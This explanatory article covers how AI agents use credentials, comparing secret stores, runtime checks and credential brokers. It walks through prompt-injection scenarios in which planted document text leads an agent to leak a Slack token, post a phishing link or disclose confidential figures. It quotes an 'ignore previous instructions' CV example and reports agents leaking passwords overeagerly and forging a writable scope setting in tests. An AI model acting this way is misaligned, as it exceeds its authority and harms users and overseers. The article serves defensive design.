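# Monitoring how AI agents use credentials, compared with controlling where secrets are stored

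## Agents, credentials and the two places to control them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. These tools may query a database, edit files, send messages or issue refunds. Most of them act on a service where somebody holds an account, so the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves authority to a service, such as an API key (a secret string that a service issues to a program), an access token, a password or a certificate.

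People who run agents can protect credentials at two points: when they are read and when they are used. To control who reads a credential, they usually keep it in a secret store (also called a vault), which holds credentials and controls which people and programs may read them. To control what is done with a credential, they can record its uses, limit them or block some of them. For ordinary software, controlling who reads a credential provides much of the protection needed, because a program uses its credential as its programmers wrote it to. An agent's actions, however, depend on what it reads, including material from strangers.

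The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one standard, the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

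### How an agent makes an authenticated call

The language model never contacts the outside service itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer gives the model a description of each tool, and the model emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Other code then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model emits no more requests. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps. Neither description includes a step for credentials, which the surrounding code uses when it runs the operation.

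Suppose a user asks an agent to read the week's project documents and post a summary to one channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service. In outline:

1. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a description of two tools, one for reading documents and one for posting to Slack.
2. The model requests the documents. The program fetches them and adds their text to the model's input.
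3. The model requests a post, and fills in two arguments: the channel and the text.
4. The program turns this into a web request to Slack and attaches the Slack token.
5. Slack checks the token and what it permits, then posts the message or returns an error.

In step 4, the program can attach the token without passing it to the model, which receives only the tool's description and results. The agent may still be able to get the token through its other tools. For example, an agent that can run shell commands can often read the configuration files and environment variables (named settings that the operating system passes to a program) where developers tend to leave keys.

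Slack's *Keeping up with the JSONs* (2017) states that Slack's tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard that governs how programs present such tokens on the web, says that anyone who has a bearer token can use it in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. A copied token therefore works just as well as the original. A sender-constrained token, by contrast, works only together with a private key held by its rightful owner. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a bearer token in a web address, because addresses tend to end up in logs.

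A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* lists one scope for posting a message, `chat:write`. Slack returns one kind of error if the token has expired or an administrator has revoked it, and another if the token is valid but lacks the necessary scope. The first is a failure of authentication, which checks whose token it is, and the second is a failure of authorisation, which checks whether the token allows the operation. An app must also be a member of a channel to post in it, unless the channel is public and the app has Slack's *chat:write.public scope*.

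All of these checks concern the token, the app and the channel. The call doesn't include the user's request to the agent, so Slack can't compare the message with that request.

### Releasing a secret and allowing a use

When a program requests a secret, the store checks who is making the request and which secret it is for, then either releases the secret or refuses. Once the program has a copy of the secret, the store is not involved again until the next request.

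Whether to allow a use must be decided again for every call, and the decision can draw on much more information, including the operation, the channel, the text, the time and perhaps the task that led to the call. Slack makes a basic check when it verifies scope. The program around the model can apply a stricter check before it sends anything, as can a person who approves each post or a credential broker. A broker sits between the agent and the service and issues temporary tokens or adds the real credential to a request.

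In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) distinguished between setting conditions for releasing information to a program and controlling the information once the program has it, which they called putting strings on information. Their example was a person who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that few systems had such strings and that the mechanisms were incomplete. They were thinking of documents, but the distinction applies readily to credentials, which are valuable only for what they let the holder do.

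### Three ways for the Slack task to go wrong

A prompt injection is text that redirects an agent towards someone else's goal when the agent reads it. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. An injected action is an action the agent takes because of such text.

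Suppose an outside contractor wrote one of the project documents in the Slack task and planted instructions in it. It helps to distinguish three outcomes.

In case A, the agent leaks the Slack token. The planted text tells the agent to find the token and send it to a web address that the contractor controls. The contractor can then post from any computer without the agent while the token is valid.

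In case B, the token stays where it is, but the agent uses it on a channel outside the task. The agent follows the planted text and sends a second message, with a link to a fake login page, to the company's announcements channel. The app is a member of that channel because another team uses it for reminders. Slack publishes the message because the token is valid, it has the right scope and the app is a member.

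In case C, the agent uses the right token to post one message to the right channel. Following an instruction in the planted text, it includes figures from a confidential budget that it can also read. The contractor is in the channel and reads them.

Jones and Hardt tell developers to keep bearer tokens secret, both in storage and in transit over the network. This advice helps against case A but not against B or C, where no unauthorized party ever gets the token. B and C are both in-scope misuse, meaning harmful use that the credential's scope permits. In case B, the channel differs from the one the user named, and a fairly simple rule could compare the two. In case C, the only difference is in free text that changes every week anyway, and an injected call can even be identical to one the user wanted.

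Case A can happen without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. This was an overeager action, meaning one that the agent took in pursuit of the user's goal but that the user had not authorised. The exposed passwords still need replacing, even though no attacker was involved.

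### The confused deputy

Cases B and C have a well-known precedent in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

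Every check in the story worked. The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it wrote to the file. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. A deputy is a program that acts for others, and a confused deputy can be tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

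Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could block writes to its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical "ands" and "ors".

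His own solution was the capability, a single unforgeable object that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

In case B, the Slack token corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the name of the announcements channel corresponds to the billing file's name. The agent is in a worse position than the compiler, because Hardy's culprit was the user who ran the compiler, whereas the contractor never ran the agent and only wrote something that it later read.

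### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also contains eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and two of them bear directly on the Slack task.

Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Here it would mean leaving out `chat:write.public` and making the app a member of one channel only. Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes* describes an even narrower credential, the incoming webhook, which lets an app post to a single channel. A webhook is close to Hardy's capability, because its address both identifies the channel and carries the permission to post there. Replacing the token with a webhook eliminates case B and, in case A, limits the thief to one channel, where the token might have given access to dozens.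 Case C is unaffected, because the job requires posting text to that channel and no smaller privilege would allow it.

Complete mediation is the principle that every access to every object must be checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from it that a system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A secret store that releases a long-lived bearer token comes close to what they warned against, since one check at release covers every later use. Slack does check each call, but only against the token's scope, and it identifies the app as the source. The request doesn't identify the contractor whose text prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues argue for making the decision at the moment of the tool call, and for checking whether the right person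 authorised this particular action in its context, as well as whether the agent holds a credential. This is complete mediation with a much stricter standard, and it requires some record of what the user delegated.

### Why agents differ from fixed services

Security engineers have applied these principles for decades to services that hold credentials and act for many users. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was workable because of an assumption that an ordinary program's choice of what to request follows from its source code. An attacker who wants to change the request must therefore change the code or steal the credential. In an agent, the model generates the arguments of each call, and they depend on everything in the model's input. Nobody can list the calls in advance, and an outsider can influence them by placing text in a document, an email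 or a support ticket that the agent reads.

Baig and colleagues draw the consequence for systems in which many customers ("tenants") share one database and each request names a tenant. If E(p) is the set of tenants that the caller p may read, and an attacker can steer the agent, then

Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over all t in E(p).

One successful injection exposes everything the credential covers, however small the task. For the Slack token, that means every channel where the app can post.

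The weakness arises because language models take in instructions and data in the same stream of text. A spokesman for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said that for a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* borrows Hardy's term and recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A model may resist most planted instructions in practice, but this doesn't guarantee that it will resist all of them. As Baig and colleagues point out, a run of successful tests puts a bound on the failure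 rate but cannot show that failure is impossible.

Their own remedy is to take the choice away from the model. OpenAI similarly advises developers, for reasons of reliability, not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. For example, a Slack tool could fix the channel in code and leave only the text to the model. Baig and colleagues tested the idea in 373 trials across eight model configurations. When the tenant was an argument, correctly checked against the caller's entitlement, the service granted all 26 requests that went outside the task. Those requests came from 41 trials in which the agent had a plausible pretext for asking. When the argument was removed, no tool call could express such a request, but in 12 of 56 trials the agent forged the scope setting, which the test setup had left writable. These are small numbers from a single system, but the escapes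 are a failure of complete mediation, because the agent could still change the value that the check relied on.

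## What control over stored secrets prevents and what it cannot see

Developers usually keep an agent's credential in an environment variable, a configuration file, the operating system's keychain or a secret store. The choice makes a large difference to who can read the credential, but almost none to what they can do with it afterwards.

### From environment variables to secret stores

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that most MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol) receive their credentials through environment variables or command-line arguments. These credentials often come from a configuration file that the user's AI application manages. Trail of Bits saw this in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

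Environment variables and configuration files offer little protection for keys. A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts, so each script that the agent runs gets a copy of every key. Any program that runs under the user's account can usually read the configuration file too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "ambient authority" for access that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it that particular credential.

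Researchers studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. From a marketplace of 170,226 skills they sampled 17,022, picked out 3,156 that handled credentials suspiciously, and ran those in isolated containers with fake keys. They confirmed that 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by malicious design. In the most common flaw, a developer prints a key while testing a script and forgets to remove the line. This accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws in the careless skills. In an ordinary program the key would appear on a screen, but agent software feeds a script's printed output back into the model's input, where an attacker can use a planted instruction to extract it. Moving the key into a store would not fix this, since the script would fetch the key from the store and then print it.

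A keychain, such as the one built into macOS or Windows, encrypts credentials on disk and unlocks them when the user logs in. That helps if somebody steals the laptop, but it helps less against an agent, which runs while the credentials are unlocked. Depending on the system and its settings, the keychain releases a credential to any program the user runs or only to approved ones, and an agent with a shell can often run an approved program.

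A secret store moves credentials off the machine. In AWS Secrets Manager, the store from Amazon's cloud division, a program can retrieve a secret only if the administrators' access policy allows it. The coding assistant in Udinmwen's account read all of its computer's environment variables. It would have had no passwords to leak if the developers had kept them in a store and had not copied them back into the environment at start-up, as many developers do.

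### What goes into the decision, and what the log records

The store's decision has this form:

Release(requester, secret, circumstances of the request) = the secret's value, or a refusal.

A secret store decides whether to allow a read based on information about the read itself, which can include the network the request comes from. It doesn't consider what the program will do with the secret later, and with an agent it usually couldn't, because the model hasn't chosen the operation yet. A program that needs the Slack token for one post can therefore make any post the token allows.

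The logs stop at the same point. AWS records all calls to Secrets Manager in its CloudTrail logs. HashiCorp's *Audit logging* describes a stricter design for the company's store, Vault. Auditing is off on a new installation, but once an administrator switches it on, Vault refuses any request it can't log. Google Cloud's *Secret Manager Audit Logging* classes reading a secret's value as a data access event. *Enable Data Access audit logs*, also from Google Cloud, states that such events are not logged by default except for some BigQuery services, so an organisation that never changed the setting has no record of who read its secrets.

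Suppose logging is on, and the program around the Slack agent reads its token from Secrets Manager at nine in the morning. AWS advises programs to cache secrets, which means keeping a copy in memory instead of requesting the secret each time. AWS's *Get a Secrets Manager secret value using Python with client-side caching* gives one hour as the default interval for refreshing the copy. By ten o'clock, a busy agent has made 4,000 calls to Slack, but CloudTrail has only one entry for the token, which records which identity read it and when. That entry would be the same whether all 4,000 calls were harmless or call number 2,317 sent the fake login link from case B, so no analysis of the log could reveal the difference.

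The read log is still useful. It can show a program reading a secret it never needed before, or reading two hundred secrets in a minute. After a theft, it helps establish which programs had a copy of the stolen secret.

### Rotation

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one on a schedule. AWS can do this automatically as often as every four hours. If the old credential stops working at each change, a thief can use a stolen one for at most four hours, and for two on average if the theft happens at a random time.

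A leaked credential can keep working for years if it isn't rotated. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, confirmed a set of leaked credentials as valid in 2022. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* states that over 64% of them still worked when retested in January 2026.

Rotation does not stop an agent from misusing a credential it is entitled to use. The agent's program reads the new value after each change, so an injected call still works.

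### The Corvic study

Some stores go further and never give the credential to the agent's program. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The vault adds the credential to a request outside the agent's own code. All five authors work for Corvic AI, so the company was testing its own product.

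They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, inside the isolated environment where the product runs an agent's code. Each experiment had one connector, Corvic's term for a stored link to an outside service together with its credential. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

One experiment used a connector to FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service, and mostly looked for the credential. The probes searched the environment variables, 12 file locations where credentials are often stored, and the internal addresses from which cloud machines obtain their own credentials. The other experiment used a connector to GitHub and mostly checked that the credential worked where it should and nowhere else.

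The GitHub call succeeded although the code that made it held no key. None of the 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a credential, and none of the 12 files existed. Three echo services, websites that send back whatever request they receive, returned no trace of a key. OpenAI's API, which neither connector was meant for, responded that authentication was missing. The cloud addresses didn't respond within six seconds.

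Kenney and colleagues report 16 probes in seven control domains: attaching the credential only to the configured host, the process environment, the file system, disclosure to other sites, visibility of the credential to the calling code, cloud machine credentials, and whether an authorised call works. All 16 gave the expected result.

The FRED connector, however, failed to fetch data. Its configuration put the key in an Authorization header, but FRED requires it as a URL parameter, so FRED rejected the call, though nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored function and security separately, and the 16 probes apparently include the successful GitHub call but not the failed FRED call. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that connectors generally work.

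The probes are good evidence only that code in this sandbox couldn't find the key in the usual places. They didn't test redirects, a compromised destination, or whether the product's audit log is complete. None of them involved planted instructions for a model to obey.

The study also scores eight threats before and after the vault is added, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The authors call these scores expert judgments and use them only to set priorities.

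| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection (planted text in material the agent reads) | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
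| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The score for the over-privileged connector drops only from 20 to 15 because the vault doesn't narrow what the service allows. A token that can delete files can still delete them, whoever holds it. The drop for prompt injection, from 25 to 12, is harder to assess. Presumably the score falls because an injected agent can no longer give the key away, but the experiments don't measure this. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable extension of their work would be to run an established injection benchmark against a vault. They also write that these two threats move least, which contradicts their own numbers, since prompt injection falls by 13 points and leaks through logs by only 8. The two threats do have the highest remaining scores. Kenney and colleagues conclude that custody of the credential is "necessary rather than sufficient", which is fairly candid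 for a vendor.

### How many credentials are outside any store

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. GitGuardian, one of these companies, counted 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets (secrets written directly into code or configuration) in public GitHub commits in 2025, an increase of 34%. But the number of public commits rose by 43% in the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

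The baseline is also uncertain. GitGuardian reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024 in its previous edition, as quoted by Kenney and colleagues, but now reports 21 million. The rise would be about 21% if measured from the older figure. The company may have changed its detectors or its rules for removing duplicates, and Kenney and colleagues warn that such choices affect the count.

The AI-related figures are smaller but have grown faster. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services in 2025, up 81%. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and could confirm that 2,117 of them were valid. About 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool, because a developer still decides what to publish.

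Chen and colleagues report a non-vendor figure consistent with this. Of the 107 skills with hard-coded credentials, 72% had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. However, they give no corresponding share for skills without leaked keys, so readers cannot tell whether 72% is high. More usefully, they found that after developers removed credentials from the original repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories. Developers therefore still need to revoke a key at the service after deleting it from a file.

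Two other vendors looked at how agents authenticate. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* found that 53% of MCP servers rely on long-lived keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% on OAuth, which lets a user delegate limited access without sharing a password. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* found that chatbots with access to company systems use hard-coded credentials for 51% of their external actions. Of those chatbots, 65.4% had never been used but still had live access. Token Security's figures come from its own customers, who may not be typical.

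The company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, explains the habit in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. He says a hard-coded key is the fastest way to get a demo working, and many people who now build agents are business users who know passwords and API keys but not OAuth.

### Whether to put controls before runtime first

Numbers like these can make cleaning up credentials seem like the obvious first step. McDaniel (2026) argues for this in *AI Agent Threat Response*, writing on behalf of GitGuardian, where he works. His main argument is that an alert may arrive after an agent has already used a key. Agents work fast, and one with a valid key can look completely normal until some sequence of actions reveals a problem. He concludes that organisations should concentrate on what an agent can reach before anything goes wrong.

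He concedes a fair amount to detection. A coding agent may legitimately read files, run commands and send web requests, and only a monitor that follows the whole session will notice when it reads a file of keys, extracts one and sends it out. His recommended order is to make an inventory of agents and MCP servers, find and fix exposed credentials, enforce guardrails, and plant canary credentials, which have no legitimate use. Detection at runtime then covers the manipulation that nobody could predict. (A canary credential raises an alarm only when somebody uses it, so that item seems to belong under detection as well.)

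Besides speed, another reason to clean up stray credentials is that agents act through every credential they can find, including keys in log files and open command-line sessions (McDaniel, 2026, *AI Insider Threat*). Suppose a company gives the Slack agent a webhook for one channel, but an administrator's token is in a log file on the same machine. The agent can then reach everything the administrator can, and a monitor that watches only the webhook will miss that access.

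McDaniel's evidence about laptops is weaker. He writes that over 44% of developer laptops lost more than ten valid credentials to campaigns such as Shai-Hulud, a series of attacks through infected software packages. But his chart's caption describes them as compromised machines, and GitGuardian reports that 59% of the machines in the dataset on the second Shai-Hulud wave were automated build systems, not personal workstations.

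The main objection to relying on storage controls is that they don't stop agents from misusing access they have been granted. In the interview with Help Net Security, Apelblat describes a customer support system made of several agents. Someone submits a ticket claiming to be locked out of an administrator account, gives the account number and asks for a reset. One agent reads the ticket and passes the number to another, which has permission to reset any customer's credentials and does so. Neither checks whether the sender has any right to the account. No credential leaks in this example, and every secret could be in a well-run store throughout.

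Apelblat adds that conventional monitoring would miss this too, because its logs contain only valid actions by a trusted identity. So the example doesn't favour detection over storage, but it does show that "before runtime" covers two different things: who can read a credential and how much the credential permits. Limiting the reset agent to the account of the person who sent the ticket would have stopped the attack. That limit has to be set in the credential or in the service that accepts it, because a policy on who can read secrets can't set it.

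McDaniel's point about speed also applies only to alerts. A check that holds each call until the call passes is also a runtime control, and it acts before the damage. His order of work is sensible for exposed credentials, which an organisation can find and revoke today, but it is a poor reason to postpone controlling how credentials are used.

### Cases A, B and C under storage control alone

In case A, planted text tells the agent to send the Slack token to the contractor. If the token is in an environment variable, the agent can easily take it. An ordinary secret store may help less than expected, because the agent's own program is authorised to request the token. If the agent can run code under that program's identity, it can request the token, and the store will release it and log a normal read. If the agent finds the cached copy instead, the store logs nothing new. The access policy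 does protect credentials that belong to other programs, and rotation can limit the contractor's use of the token to a few hours. The theft itself fails only if the token never enters the agent's environment, as in the Corvic tests.

Controlling the store does not prevent Case B, since the store released the token for posting. A webhook for the one channel would prevent it, but somebody must first create that narrower credential at Slack, because the store can only release or withhold a credential, not limit what it permits.

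The outcome of case C, in which budget figures end up in an otherwise normal post, depends on the same limit. If the budget has its own credential and the policy denies the agent that credential, the agent has no figures to disclose. If one credential opens both the project documents and the budget, the store will release it because the agent needs it for its job.

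## Routing each credential use through a broker

A credential broker stays involved longer than a secret store because the agent has to go through it for every call, or at least for every new short-lived token. It matters a lot whether the broker handles the calls or only the tokens.

### One request through a proxy

Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, describes a broker that handles every call. It is called agentgateway, and his company, Solo, sells an enterprise edition of it. The agent presents a token that proves which user it works for. An outside service would reject that token, so it is only a placeholder, which the broker swaps for the real credential on the way out. For the Slack task, the sequence would be roughly this:

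1. When the agent's program connects to the broker, the user logs in through the company's usual login page, and the program gets a signed token that identifies the user.
2. The model requests the post. The program sends the broker the channel and the text, along with the signed token.
3. The broker looks for a stored Slack token belonging to this user. The first time, it finds none, so it returns an error with a web address where the user can approve access. Slack then issues a token to the broker, which stores it under that user and that service.
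4. The program repeats the call. The broker checks it against a policy, puts the Slack token in place of the placeholder and forwards the call to an MCP server, which calls Slack.
5. Slack's response comes back along the same path, without the credential.

In case A, the contractor now receives a placeholder token that Slack rejects, but the broker might still accept it. Unless the broker ties the placeholder to a particular machine or key, anyone who has a copy and can reach the broker over the network can send calls through it. In Posta's diagram, the broker puts the real credential in the request it sends to the MCP server, although he writes that the server never sees it. An MCP server that logs its incoming requests would therefore log the Slack token.

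The broker can stop case B because the request names the announcements channel, and a rule can check that channel against the ones this agent may use. In case C, the broker receives the full text of the message, including the budget figures, but nothing in the request marks them as confidential.

### Three broker models

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares this arrangement with two others. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted it as an individual on 29 March 2026. The draft was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless he posted a new version, and there is no sign of one, so it is best read as one person's design. Sweeney (2026), also submitting as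 an individual, has since proposed another protocol in the same area in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*.

Hartman's three models differ in what they hand to the agent.

| | Proxying | Minting | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | A token that works only at the broker | A real token that lasts seconds to minutes | The long-lived credential, until the broker revokes it |
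| Broker holds | The real credential, which it needs for every call | The real credential, which it needs once per token | The same credential as the agent |
| Broker can observe | Every request and response | Each request for a token | Each request to borrow the credential |
| Main cost | An extra network hop per call, and a component that must understand every service's format | Works only where the service can issue short-lived tokens | A failed revocation leaves the credential live |

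Hartman recommends minting wherever the service supports it. For example, Amazon's cloud can issue temporary keys with a restricted policy, and GitHub can issue short-lived tokens limited to chosen repositories. The broker does a little work at the start, and the agent then calls the service directly at full speed.

He advises against lending except for old services that offer nothing better. He doesn't discuss the practical difficulty that a revoked credential can't be used again, so the broker needs a new one for the next task. A service that can create and cancel keys on demand is already close to supporting minting. With any other service, somebody would have to create the keys by hand.

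### What a minting broker cannot see

In Hartman's sample request, an agent asks for a token, valid for 60 seconds, to post a weekly summary in the Slack channel `#engineering`. If the broker approves the request and mints the token, the agent calls Slack directly, so the broker has no record of how many times the agent posted or what it wrote.

At the busy agent's rate of 4,000 calls an hour, a 60-second token covers about 67 calls. Minting these tokens therefore gives the organisation one record per minute, instead of the one per hour it got from the store. The short lifetime also limits how long a stolen token is useful and lets the broker refuse to issue the next one. But the broker still cannot observe any of the 67 calls.

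In case B, minting works only if the service can issue a token as narrow as the approval. If the token were valid in `#engineering` alone, Slack would refuse the post to the announcements channel. If it were valid in every channel the app belongs to, Slack would publish the fake login link, and the broker's records would show an approved request for `#engineering`. Slack's `chat:write` scope doesn't name a channel, so the second outcome is the realistic one. (The sample request asks for `channels:write`, which isn't the scope Slack lists for posting. It is a small slip, but anyone who writes broker policies has to get such details right for every service.)

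Hartman acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage with a short-lived token. He recommends monitoring what happens after the token is issued, but only at the most advanced of three feature levels. His log format has an entry type for each use of a credential, but a minting broker could get that information only from the service's own logs.

Posta thinks Hartman's order should be reversed and that most companies should start with proxying. He has a product to sell, but his argument is good. A minted token is still a usable secret in the agent's memory, and many services can't mint tokens. He says GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Jira won't exchange a company's own login for one of their tokens, so a user has to approve access once and the broker has to store the resulting credential. Posta only briefly mentions a stronger reason for using a proxy with agents that read text from strangers.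 Of the three approaches, only the proxy can monitor the agent's calls, though it's less clear whether it can judge them.

### Separating the decision from the credential

Hartman splits the broker into two components. The policy decision point approves or refuses each request and has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point fetches the credential from the vault and mints the token, but it makes no policy decisions and accepts only signed approvals from the other component.

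The agent must send a structured request that names the service, operation, resource and duration, with a short explanation. The component that decides has to ignore the explanation, because a hijacked agent could write whatever is most likely to win approval. It relies instead on the agent's identity, the rules for the requested operation and the agent's past behaviour, and it passes riskier requests to a person. This means that what the user asked for doesn't affect automatic approvals.

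Separating the deciding component from the delivery component gives only partial protection. An attacker who takes over the deciding component can't read stored keys, but he can sign approvals, and if he also controls an agent, he can have tokens minted for it. If he takes over the delivery component instead, he doesn't need approvals, because that component has access to the vault. Hartman limits how long credentials stay in memory by having the delivery component fetch a credential, mint the token and immediately erase the credential. He accepts that an attacker could still capture the credential during that time. A proxy exposes credentials in memory more often because it needs them for every call.

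The design that Posta outlines for Solo's product goes further by requiring a separate service to authorise each decryption. The component that stores the encrypted tokens can't decrypt them by itself, so an intruder there would need the service's approval for every token, and the service could refuse or raise an alarm.

### Tokens that work only with a key

A minted token is normally a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. To prevent this, Hartman proposes DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a method specified in RFC 9449 in 2023 that lets only the client a token was issued to use it. As he describes it, the agent generates a cryptographic key pair for the session and sends the public key to the broker, which ties the token to that key. For each call, the agent signs a proof with the private key, and the service checks both the token and the proof.

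DPoP helps against case A if the private key doesn't leak along with the token. Both are in the memory of the same program, so an agent that can run arbitrary code there might leak both. DPoP does nothing against cases B and C, because the agent makes the harmful call itself with its own key, and the proof is valid.

The larger problem is adoption, because the server that issues the token has to bind it to the key, and the service that receives the token has to check the proof on every request. If either doesn't, the token is an ordinary bearer token. Posta says that GitHub's personal tokens, API keys and the great majority of tokens for online business software have no such check. Hartman's fallback for these services is to have the proxy check the proof and then attach the real credential. He also states that DPoP must be used, so following his draft strictly would send most traffic through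 the proxy, roughly as Posta recommends. But Hartman's minimum version of the system leaves out DPoP, so it is unclear how strictly he means the requirement.

### Keeping agents from going around the broker

A broker is useless if the agent can call the service without it, using one of the stray keys that McDaniel warned about.

Hartman takes his countermeasures from products that companies already use to supervise employees' access to cloud services. The agent should have no network route to the vault and no permission to read secrets. Firewall rules should block direct connections from the agent to any service behind the broker, because a compromised agent won't go through the broker unless it has to. Someone should also compare the service's logs with the broker's and look for calls that the broker didn't record.

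The firewall rule conflicts with his preferred model, the minting broker, which gives the agent a token so that it can call the service directly. The rule blocks those direct calls. Another of his suggestions resolves the conflict by having a small program beside the agent intercept outgoing traffic and forward only calls that carry a token from the broker. But that program is effectively a proxy. If it can decrypt the traffic, it can also read the channel and the text, and minting loses much of its speed advantage.

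Hartman notes that network rules may not be feasible on shared development machines where agents don't run in isolated containers. An agent can also send secrets out through a site that the rules allow, for example by posting a stolen key to Slack.

### When part of the broker fails

Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when the broker fails. Under Hartman's rule, no agent gets a new credential if the deciding component, the delivery component, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. If only the service that contacts human approvers is down, low-risk requests go ahead and the rest fail.

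Agents that depend on a broker can't work for long without it. When a proxy stops, every call through it stops too. Minting tokens only delays the failure. Hartman's tokens can't be renewed, so with a lifetime of 60 seconds, an outage would stop every agent within about a minute, although his comparison table lists minting as having no single point of failure.

Engineers under pressure to restore service may secretly create a way around the broker and leave it in place. Hartman therefore provides an official emergency route. Two people must authorise it, and it closes after 30 minutes by default. Requests that use it skip the policy decision but are still logged. Whether staff would use this route in the middle of the night is a matter of governance, which is how Hartman describes the whole problem.

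### How far a broker confines a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) set a demanding standard in *Delegation Without Trust* by asking whether an agent can exceed the authority it received even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling agents.

They first examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are toolkits for building agents, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token replayed elsewhere, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't require, and a compromised sub-agent (an agent given part of another agent's work). The three toolkits had no built-in protection against any of them. MCP had partial protection against replay, because each token is valid at only one server. Their methods were uneven, since they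 ran LangGraph with a scripted agent but inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification.

None of the toolkits claims to be an authorisation system, so the absence of protection isn't really a defect in them, but developers who assume they are protected are exposed. Practice looks worse than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools with no authentication.

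They then wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. An agent that passes work to a sub-agent must ask the broker for a new token. The new token is tied to the sub-agent's identity and can only be narrower than the agent's own. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model. The broker blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held a shared bearer token.

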